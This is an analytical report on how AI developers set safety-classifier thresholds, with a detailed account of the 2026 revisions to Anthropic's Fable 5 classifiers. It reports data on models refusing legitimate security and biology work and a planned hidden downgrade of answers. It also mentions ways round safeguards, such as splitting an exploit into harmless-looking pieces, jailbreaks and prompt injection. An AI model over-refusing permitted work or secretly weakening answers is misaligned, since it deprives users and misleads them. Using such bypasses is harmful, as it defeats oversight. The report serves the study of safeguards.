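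A false refusal harms both the user and the developer. The user loses time, and some work never gets done, which can leave a server unpatched or slow the search for a treatment. The developer loses the user's trust, and if the user moves to a system with weaker safeguards, the developer can no longer monitor them. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer's blog post, describes several of these harms. The engineer asked Claude to look for security weaknesses in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

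The table gives invented ranges for one kind of request, which asks for a working exploit for a known software flaw. The last two columns show the blocking threshold when one quantity takes its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Threshold at low value | Threshold at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the requester acts | 3% | 10% | 30% | 5.3% | 0.55% |
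| Uplift in the chance of success | 0.1 points | 1 point | 10 points | 14% | 0.17% |
| Damage from a successful attack | $300,000 | $1 million | $3 million | 5.3% | 0.55% |
| Chance that nothing stops it later | 40% | 60% | 90% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Lost working time | $2 | $7 | $20 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Defensive work not done | $0.20 | $2 | $20 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Lost trust and departures | $0.30 | $1 | $3 | 1.5% | 2.0% |

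With every quantity at its middle value, a miss costs $600 and a false refusal $10, so the cost ratio is 60 and the threshold is 1.6%. Varying uplift across its range moves the threshold most, by a factor of more than 80. Uplift has the widest range of the four factors that multiply to give the cost of a miss, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the cost ratio tenfold. "Defensive work not done" has an equally wide range but matters much less, because it is only one term in a sum. The threshold would be 92% if all seven quantities were at the values that most favour answering, and 0.003% if they were at the values that most favour refusing.

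There is little evidence on uplift, especially for biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 language models. The trial found no statistically significant uplift overall, though there were signs of it on individual steps. Many people in both groups failed to finish the whole procedure, so the trial could easily have missed an effect. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

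The evidence on cyber attacks shows what the models can do more clearly than how much they help attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. How much that helps an attacker depends on their other tools. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. Opus 5.5, a less capable model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. An attacker who already had an unguarded equivalent of Opus 5.5 would gain about eight points on this measure, and one with much weaker tools would gain far more.

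### The case for tolerating false refusals

Some harms may be large enough to outweigh almost any number of false refusals. Suppose that answering a harmful request about a pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost of that miss is $10 million, as much as a million false refusals at $10 each.

Developers' safety frameworks reflect this reasoning by calling for safeguards once a model might be dangerous, before anyone has shown that it is. Marshall and colleagues review several recent decisions. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability. Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro, although it placed the model below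 its critical level.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal so that it could release the model safely and soon. It had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but no longer trusted this to be enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models. This skill is needed for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

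The weak point of the pandemic calculation is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. A figure a thousand times lower would cut the cost ratio from a million to 1,000. The $10 cost of a false refusal may also be far too low in medicine. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein designers. If a false refusal in that field delayed treatments enough to cost $1,000 on average, the ratio would fall from a million to 10,000. That would still justify a low threshold, but one a hundred times higher.

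### Objections from defenders and biologists

Security professionals object that caution hinders their legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways to attack a system, and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing the claim from those same prompts cut the rate to 13.7%.

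These rates are a poor guide to today's classifiers because Campbell and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, measured the models' own refusals rather than classifier flags, and counted vague answers as refusals. A classifier also has good reason to ignore a typed claim of authorisation, since an attacker can type it too. Treating the claim as a warning sign makes sense only if attackers use it more often than defenders do, and data on defenders alone cannot show whether they do.

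Another objection is that refusals barely slow determined attackers, who can use something else. ./techtipsy points out that criminals can run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Marshall and colleagues found that alternatives are easy to find in biology. They gave 398 risky prompts to 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379, and six models together answered 388.

But an answer from a weak model may be worth little. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer, right or wrong, and they note that open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. A strict threshold on a leading model therefore withholds whatever its answers add over those of open-weight models. That gap could shrink, so a developer needs to keep re-estimating uplift. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight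 ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first.

The two objections partly weaken each other, because if GLM 5.3 is good enough for criminals, it is also good enough for defenders. It did fix the engineer's product. Campbell and colleagues reply that defenders often work under rules that limit them to guarded models, while attackers can use any model. The harm to defenders therefore depends on how many of them cannot switch, which the study did not measure.

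Biologists make the more technical complaint that the extra refusals catch no extra harm. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on matched protein-design tasks with different targets, such as a human protein in the benign version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. It also included a separate set of 15 requests for plainly harmful help.

| Model | Benign tasks refused | Dual-use tasks refused | Plainly harmful prompts refused |
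|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 refused benign tasks more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused all of the riskier, dual-use tasks. Refusing every dual-use task is not obviously a success, because these tasks still had a legitimate research purpose. Grok refused all the plainly harmful prompts with very few false refusals, so Opus 4.7's strictness gained nothing on this test. But the test did not include jailbreaks, and a stricter system may catch more disguised requests. Anthropic could answer the complaint by publishing recall against jailbreaks at both settings.

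Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks from published biology and 46 tasks that hid a hazard in an attached file, such as the sequence of a toxin that the user wanted to produce. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. In this test, a refusal was evidence that a task was harmless, so lowering a threshold would mostly have added false refusals.

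The test exaggerates the problem, because its routine tasks used many words like "pathogen" and its hazardous ones avoided them. Most refusals came from filters outside the main model, which apparently reacted to those words. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. The gain and the sample are both small, but the result suggests that a second stage should read the attached data.

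Better detection can reduce the trade-off between the two errors. Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro after some weeks, and it refused 73.5% of the risky prompts, up from 45.5%. Its results on 144 harmless biology questions changed by at most about two percentage points. Nearly all the refusals in the retest came from a filter outside the model, and none had in the first test.

### Why thresholds differ by harm

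Harms differ in severity, in frequency and in how closely legitimate requests resemble harmful ones. The next table shows the effects of severity and frequency for a classifier with a gap of three standard deviations. The self-harm base rate is OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other inputs are invented.

| Harm | Response | Base rate | Cost ratio | False positive rate | Recall |
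|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Block | 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 23% | 99% |
| Cyber attacks | Block | 0.1% | 60 | 0.7% | 71% |
| Self-harm | Add crisis resources | 0.05% | 500 | 2.5% | 85% |
| Harassment | Block | 1% | 5 | 0.6% | 69% |

Refusing 23% of harmless requests would be unworkable for a general chatbot. But a real classifier can easily distinguish biology from cooking, so most of these false positives would be requests from biologists. Sending most biology requests to a weaker model, as Fable did, is close to the policy in the top row. Cyber attacks and harassment have similar error rates because harassment is less severe but more common than cyber attacks.

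Harmful requests can resemble legitimate work, especially in cybersecurity, and this narrows the gap between harmless and harmful scores. If the gap for cyber attacks were two standard deviations, the best threshold would have about the same false positive rate, but recall would fall from 71% to 34%. Harassment classifiers have similar difficulty with text written by novelists and by victims quoting the abuse they received.

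Self-harm is different because refusing a true positive can do damage. Somebody who describes suicidal thoughts needs a careful answer, and a refusal could leave them more alone. The cost rule therefore has to assign a large cost to blocking these messages, even when the flag is correct. A developer can show crisis resources at a low threshold and still answer, and refuse only requests such as those for instructions on a method.

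Thresholds should also vary within a field. Marshall and colleagues divide biology into a narrow set of catastrophic topics that models should refuse for general users, a dual-use set for verified scientists, and a broad set that models should always answer. A single "biology" score cannot separate these sets, since a routine question about a dangerous virus might score higher than a vague question about evading DNA screening.

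### What a milder response changes

A developer can respond to a flag with something less than a refusal. Suppose a response costs a legitimate user $c$ and prevents a share $e$ of the harm when the request is harmful. It is better than answering normally when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + e \times C_{FN}}$$

The table applies this to the exploit example, where a miss costs $600. All the other inputs are invented.

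| Response | Cost per false positive | Share of harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | $10 | 100% | 1.6% |
| Fall back to a weaker model | $1 | 80% | 0.21% |
| Show a warning | $0.20 | 5% | 0.66% |
| Answer, then review later | $3 | 30% | 1.7% |

The threshold for fallback is about one-eighth of the threshold for blocking. A warning costs even less than fallback but does little to stop an attacker, so its threshold is higher. With review, the developer pays $3 of staff time for every flag, including correct ones, so the threshold is $3 divided by the $180 of harm that review prevents. Review happens after the model answers, so it works better against harms that take weeks of further questions than against harms that need only one reply.

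A developer that can both fall back and block needs two thresholds. Blocking prevents the 20% of harm that falling back misses, but it costs a legitimate user $9 more, so it is worthwhile only when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds about 7%. The system should answer normally below 0.21%, fall back between 0.21% and 7%, and block above 7%. Such a system flags more requests than one that can only block, but refuses fewer.

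This depends on how much the fallback model helps an attacker. If the fallback prevented only 20% of the harm, the fallback range would shrink to between 0.8% and 1.8%, and at 10% the range would disappear. If a miss costs $10 million, even a fallback that prevented 99% of the harm would leave an expected cost of $100,000 per harmful request, which is a reason to block the most dangerous biology requests outright.

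Published tests provide little evidence about this remaining harm. Anthropic showed that Fable's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on a set of cyber attack tasks. But the test blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the result does not show what an attacker could get from Opus 4.8. The evidence is better in biology, where Marshall and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 itself refused about 95% of their risky prompts. A fallback model with its own strong safeguards protects better, but it also brings back some of the false refusals that the fallback was meant to avoid.

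Even a mild response to a mistaken flag does more harm if it lasts. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company sent suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Some checks applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to move mostly to checks on single requests, so that one mistake would no longer send a user's later requests to the weaker model.

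A mistaken flag also does more harm if users cannot see the response to it. Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable's answers to some requests about developing language models without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes critics' objection that researchers could no longer trust their tests of the model. Within about a day, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. Users who get a hidden downgrade may act on a worse answer without knowing that a better one existed, and because few of them complain, the harm can look small.

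### Verified access

The text of a request often does not show who is asking. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or from somebody who has stolen it. Verified access adds information about the person, which changes the base rate of harmful requests and the costs of error for verified users.

Suppose 0.1% of all requests are cyber attacks, but only 0.01% of requests from verified security staff are. A false refusal costs these staff $50 instead of $10. Their harmless requests also look more like attacks, so the average classifier scores of the two are only two standard deviations apart instead of three. The general threshold would falsely flag about 7.5% of their harmless requests. The best threshold for this group would flag almost nothing and catch less than 1% of attacks, so the developer should block almost none of their requests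 and rely on logs. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic keep some blocks for approved users.

Verification makes the same two errors as a classifier. If 50 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the check rejects 90% of them along with 10% of the honest ones, the malicious share falls from 0.5% of applicants to 0.06% of those approved. But 995 honest applicants lose access, and the five attackers who pass get a model with fewer safeguards.

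Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Stricter login, background checks, company-controlled devices, proof of security work | Two weeks, currently longer |
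| Specialized | Organisations that test critical infrastructure | Red Team controls, managed devices, review in collaboration with the US government | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and a phone camera for the checks, which go through Anthropic's partner Persona. The programme requires the company to retain data to look for misuse. Even approved users cannot ask for help with extortion or the mass destruction of data, and they may still get false refusals on permitted work.

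Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days in July 2026 and, according to its October guidance, within seven. It later set a two-week target for Red Team applicants. Some defenders may never qualify, because Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and whether somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. An honest security team could therefore be refused because of the country it is in.

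The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 objected to the wait, the passport check and the data retention. Anthropic's current terms partly address his objections, since some organisations can keep an existing exemption from data retention. Under the same terms, patching known issues needs no verification, so the flag on his work seems to have been an ordinary false positive. That strengthens his complaint in one respect, because the programme made him do the work of correcting the classifier's mistake.

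OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. For individual access, OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and it does not offer the programme in every region. It also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they need Red access to get fewer refusals on the stronger Astra.

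Correcting a mistaken rejection can be hard. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported failing verification even though the identity check had succeeded. The user was told that the programme did not then support retries or appeals. OpenAI now allows another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still cannot override a decision. It has also admitted removing some Blue users' access because of a technical error, and asked them to reapply without guaranteeing approval.

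Anthropic planned in June to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. This follows from the cost rule, because knowing that somebody is a biologist lowers the chance that their virology question is malicious but barely changes the chance that their request to break into a bank is. Help Net Security reports that organisations can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic has also offered possible exemptions to rare disease projects that its biology classifiers might obstruct, and it assesses the biosecurity risk of applications to its science grants. Reviewing a project can catch dangerous work by a genuine scientist, which an identity check cannot.

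### Which errors developers hear about

A miss that leads to an attack can become a public incident linked to the developer, while most false refusals end when the user rephrases the request or gives up. OpenAI asks users to report wrongly rerouted requests through a feedback command, but this catches only the errors that users notice and choose to report. A journalist at Understanding AI who found that asking Fable "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade could tell thousands of readers, but few users can reach that many people.

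This can distort even a careful estimate of costs. Suppose a developer sees half of the harm from misses but only one in 100 false refusals. In the exploit example, the apparent cost ratio would be 3,000 instead of 60, and the threshold would fall from 1.6% to 0.03%. The developer would refuse far too many requests while appearing to follow the cost rule.

Other incentives work in the opposite direction. The victims of an attack suffer most of the harm, and investigators may never learn which model helped, whereas losing customers directly reduces revenue. The user in the OpenAI forum thread wrote that only the failed verification was stopping them from moving to a more expensive plan.

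Developers respond to these pressures differently. On the risky prompts that Marshall and colleagues used, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates also changed within weeks. GPT-5.5's, for example, fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. The researchers now publish refusals of risky prompts beside answers to harmless ones, so that a developer cannot look good by improving only one. Such a tracker can count false refusals only on the harmless questions it includes, so developers still need to sample their own flagged traffic to find the rest.

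## How Anthropic moved the operating point of Claude Fable's classifiers in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately strict classifiers, tightened them once and then loosened them three times. The public record of these changes to the operating point is unusually detailed for classifiers in use, but most of it concerns how often they fired and much less concerns what they missed.

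### The launch setting

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate includes correct flags as well as false positives. It covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Because it is measured per session, it can't be compared directly with the rate of 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every session had ten queries and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of queries, ten times the rate on Sonnet 4.5.

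Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, at least in Anthropic's own apps. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, programmers who used the model through the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. A false positive therefore gave some users a slightly worse answer and others no answer.

In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that the alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The usual comparison of misses and false refusals leaves out such a delay, which would also have affected the many people who never ask about biology.

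### How an average under 5% hid much higher rates

A small self-published test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
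| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise.

Half the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, so the overall rate of 36% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The samples are also small. A result of 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as 82%, and 0 out of 15 with one as high as 18%. High-school biology did worse than virology, a result emphasized in the test's write-up, but if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The test also measured only one configuration at one moment, a limitation acknowledged in the write-up, and Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the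 model.

The result is still consistent with Anthropic's average. The classifiers blocked 32 of 45 questions (71%) across high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. If 5% of sessions contained one such question and no other session triggered a flag, 3.6% of all sessions would be flagged. The average could therefore stay under 5% even if the classifiers sent a biology student to the weaker model for most questions.

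Professional evaluators found the same pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in a general index run by Artificial Analysis and refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. Vals AI, another testing company, scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered the score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond from 93% to 56%.

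Vals AI also found that Fable refused nearly all cybersecurity questions, although none of the computer security questions in the MMLU test were blocked. The most likely explanation is that exam questions are about concepts, while the cyber classifier responded to practical tasks. A developer who tested only on exam questions would have concluded that the cyber classifier caused no false positives.

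Errors can also concentrate on one account. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report filed by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. In the programming tool Claude Code, Fable fell back on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one where he typed only "hello!" One report cannot show how common this was, and the cause is unclear. But breaking down errors by subject would not have revealed the problem, because the message had no subject.

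### The dispute over a hidden safeguard

Users could see these fallbacks, unlike the weakened answers that Anthropic originally planned for some requests about developing language models. The system card, a technical document published with the model, described these as requests that appeared to be "targeting frontier LLM development".

Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile".

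Anthropic kept the restriction when it switched to a visible fallback. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, that it did not want to help foreign adversaries optimise their own chips, and that the vast majority of coding and machine learning work was unaffected. Anthropic's 0.05% figure for this safeguard is separate from the figure of under 5% for the other classifiers. The 0.05% figure matches the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured only by coincidence.

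Anthropic also stated that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives. A visible notice lets a rival developer see which requests the classifier caught and rephrase them until one gets through. To catch the same share of such attempts, the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

This is a real drawback, but the critics had the better argument. A hidden safeguard may have fewer false positives, but only the developer can check. The 120-question test worked only because each block produced an error message that outsiders could count.

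### The safety margin and the return on 1 July

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the reported technique.

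In the announcement, Anthropic also explains why Fable blocked so much. A diagram shows requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. Anthropic wants to block the harmful and ambiguous requests. It also blocks a band of probably benign requests, which it calls a safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the classifiers to block more benign requests and miss fewer harmful ones.

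A developer can create such a margin by lowering the threshold or by labelling borderline examples as harmful in the training data. Anthropic does not say how much of the margin came from each.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks that make a request look only slightly safer. In an invented example, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, measured in standard deviations, and a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score by 1.

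| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Caught when jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no margin) | 2.3% | 84% | 50% |
| 1 (with a margin) | 16% | 98% | 84% |

With the margin, the classifier catches as many jailbroken requests as it would catch plain ones without the margin. But it also produces seven times as many false positives, and a stronger jailbreak would still succeed.

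Anthropic reported that the July classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that covers only that technique. It also reported that the classifier flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

According to Anthropic, this miss had done little harm. The technique reached only into the safety margin, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The cost rule would hardly justify many extra false positives to block requests that gave attackers so little help. A better reason for the change may be that it helped end a suspension that had cut off every user.

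Some users complained in July that the model had become less intelligent since its return. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, attributes this to the classifiers. An outside benchmark company had rerun its tests and traced the drop to hard tasks that went to Opus 4.8.

### What changed in each later revision

The number of flags can fall because of a narrower policy, a better classifier or a higher threshold. The table lists what is known about each revision.

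| Revision | Reported fall | Policy boundary | Classifier | Threshold | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology update, 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Rules rewritten to allow more benign uses | Retrained | Not stated | No rate given |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | About 60% fewer cyber false positives | Moved: finding flaws in source code now allowed | Updated | Not stated | Tests on harmful examples and simulated attacks |
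| Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Described as equally robust |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the method most clearly. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates permitted from restricted content, and asked experts for comments. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. A diagram of the same kind as June's shows the classifier's boundary closer to the dual-use requests, with a narrower safety margin.

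Professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for drug development. The 85% fall mostly helped people with questions about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and a virologist may have noticed little difference. The update also followed complaints about interrupted work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

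False positives also did less harm than at launch, because flagged biology requests now went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote only one thing about misses, that it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, which could describe a recall of 90% or 99%.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the policy itself to let users look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. The company said this partly explains a 60% drop in false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the change applies to source code, and that Fable still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

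Such a change makes a percentage drop in false positives hard to interpret. In an invented example, suppose the old classifier flagged 400 requests a day that asked the model to find flaws in source code, and 600 that were harmless under either policy. The new one flags none of the first group and 400 of the second. False positives fell from 1,000 to 400 (60%) if judged by the new policy, but from 600 to 400 (33%) if judged by the old one. Anthropic has not said how much of its 60% came from the policy change.

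The system card contains some evidence of a better classifier. Anthropic used a language model to pick out purely defensive work, such as secure coding and incident response, from a sample of older models' traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Most of it should count as harmless under either policy, so the policy change probably explains little of the improvement.

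Anthropic also checked for misses. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example in a test set of harmful cyber requests. Fable 5.1 also resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had, in a test where the attacker had 400 calls to the model per attempt and could backtrack and retry when blocked. A score of nearly 100% on a test set can rule out a large loss of recall, but such a set is too easy to reveal a small one.

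Outside testers had little success either. A team at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no working exploit from it alone. They got four with help from a second, weaker model, mostly by giving Fable small pieces of the work that looked harmless. Changing the threshold would do little about such cases, because the policy allows each request on its own.

Coverage of the launch also mentioned an 85% fall in biology flags, which paddo lists among the improvements in Fable 5.1. This seems to be the fall from the August update, since Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Counting it twice would imply that nearly 98% of the original fallbacks had been removed, rather than 85%.

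Less information is available about Fable 5.2. Help Net Security reports that in early testing across three of Anthropic's products, blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology compared with Fable 5.1. For the combined fall to be 55%, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks in these two areas must have been for cybersecurity. These figures cover all blocks, including correct ones, so they are not directly comparable with the 60% fall in false positives for Fable 5.1. Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust.

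### What the safeguards cost on benchmarks

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference between their scores measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. The system card reports both scores without explaining the gap, but paddo quotes a footnote on Anthropic's launch page that attributes it to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened.

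The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error if the two sets of runs were independent, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points. If it is 5.1 points, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 5% of runs, and probably more, because Opus 4.8 would have completed some of the diverted tasks. The word "earlier" suggests that the loss may be smaller with the released version.

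paddo argues that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, which would make every intervention a false positive. The subjects that Anthropic lists, such as physics simulation and formal proofs, support this, but it describes them as the benchmark's emphasis and not as a complete list.

Other results in the system card show that the measured effect of safeguards depends on how a test scores their interventions. In Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks, safeguards affected 15 of 324 attempts. The fallback model took over in 11 of these, and the other four counted as failures, which lowered the score by at most 1.2 points. On AutomationBench, which simulates business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened. Part of the rise from 17% for Fable 5 to 31% for Fable 5.1 may therefore reflect how often the safeguards intervened and how the test scored those interventions.

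A fallback can also expose users to a model that is easier to attack. paddo quotes results from the same system card on prompt injection with the production safeguards on. In one test, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from that model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave. The comparison is not quite fair to the fallback model, because the classifiers sent it the requests that looked most dangerous. But a developer that relies on fallback has to test the weaker model against those requests too.

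### Why fewer blocks do not prove a better trade-off

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of harmless requests, and its developer wants to cut flags by 85%. The developer can raise the threshold or train a better classifier and keep the same recall. The table compares these options for ten million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The original classifier has a gap of three standard deviations.

| Version | Total flags | Harmful requests missed |
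|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000,900 | 43 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 150,800 | 203 |
| Better classifier, same recall | 150,900 | 43 |

Both changes reduce flags by 85%, and the totals differ by only about 160 flags out of 150,000. One version misses nearly five times as much harm as the other, but nobody could tell which from the drop in flags.

Raising the threshold might still be the right decision. Here it prevents about 850,000 false positives but adds 160 misses, which is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 5,300 times as bad as a false positive. If Anthropic set its launch threshold stricter than it believed the relative harm of the two errors justified, simply raising it would have been better for users.

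Users' behaviour can also lower the flag rate. A biologist whose questions trigger a fallback every day will probably take them to another model, which reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier stays the same. Comparing two versions of the classifier on the same stored traffic avoids this problem, and Anthropic did this with defensive coding for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also didn't give baselines for the percentages. Its only overall figure, under 5% of sessions, dates from launch, before the July classifier added an unknown number of flags. An 85% fall in biology fallbacks could leave one session in 200 affected or one in 2,000, depending on how much of the original total came from biology.

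Better evidence would come from running the old and new classifiers on the same harmless traffic and the same attacks, and judging the results under one policy. The tests of Fable 5.1 come close to this for cybersecurity. For the August biology update, the missing figure is recall on dual-use and harmful requests before and after the retraining.
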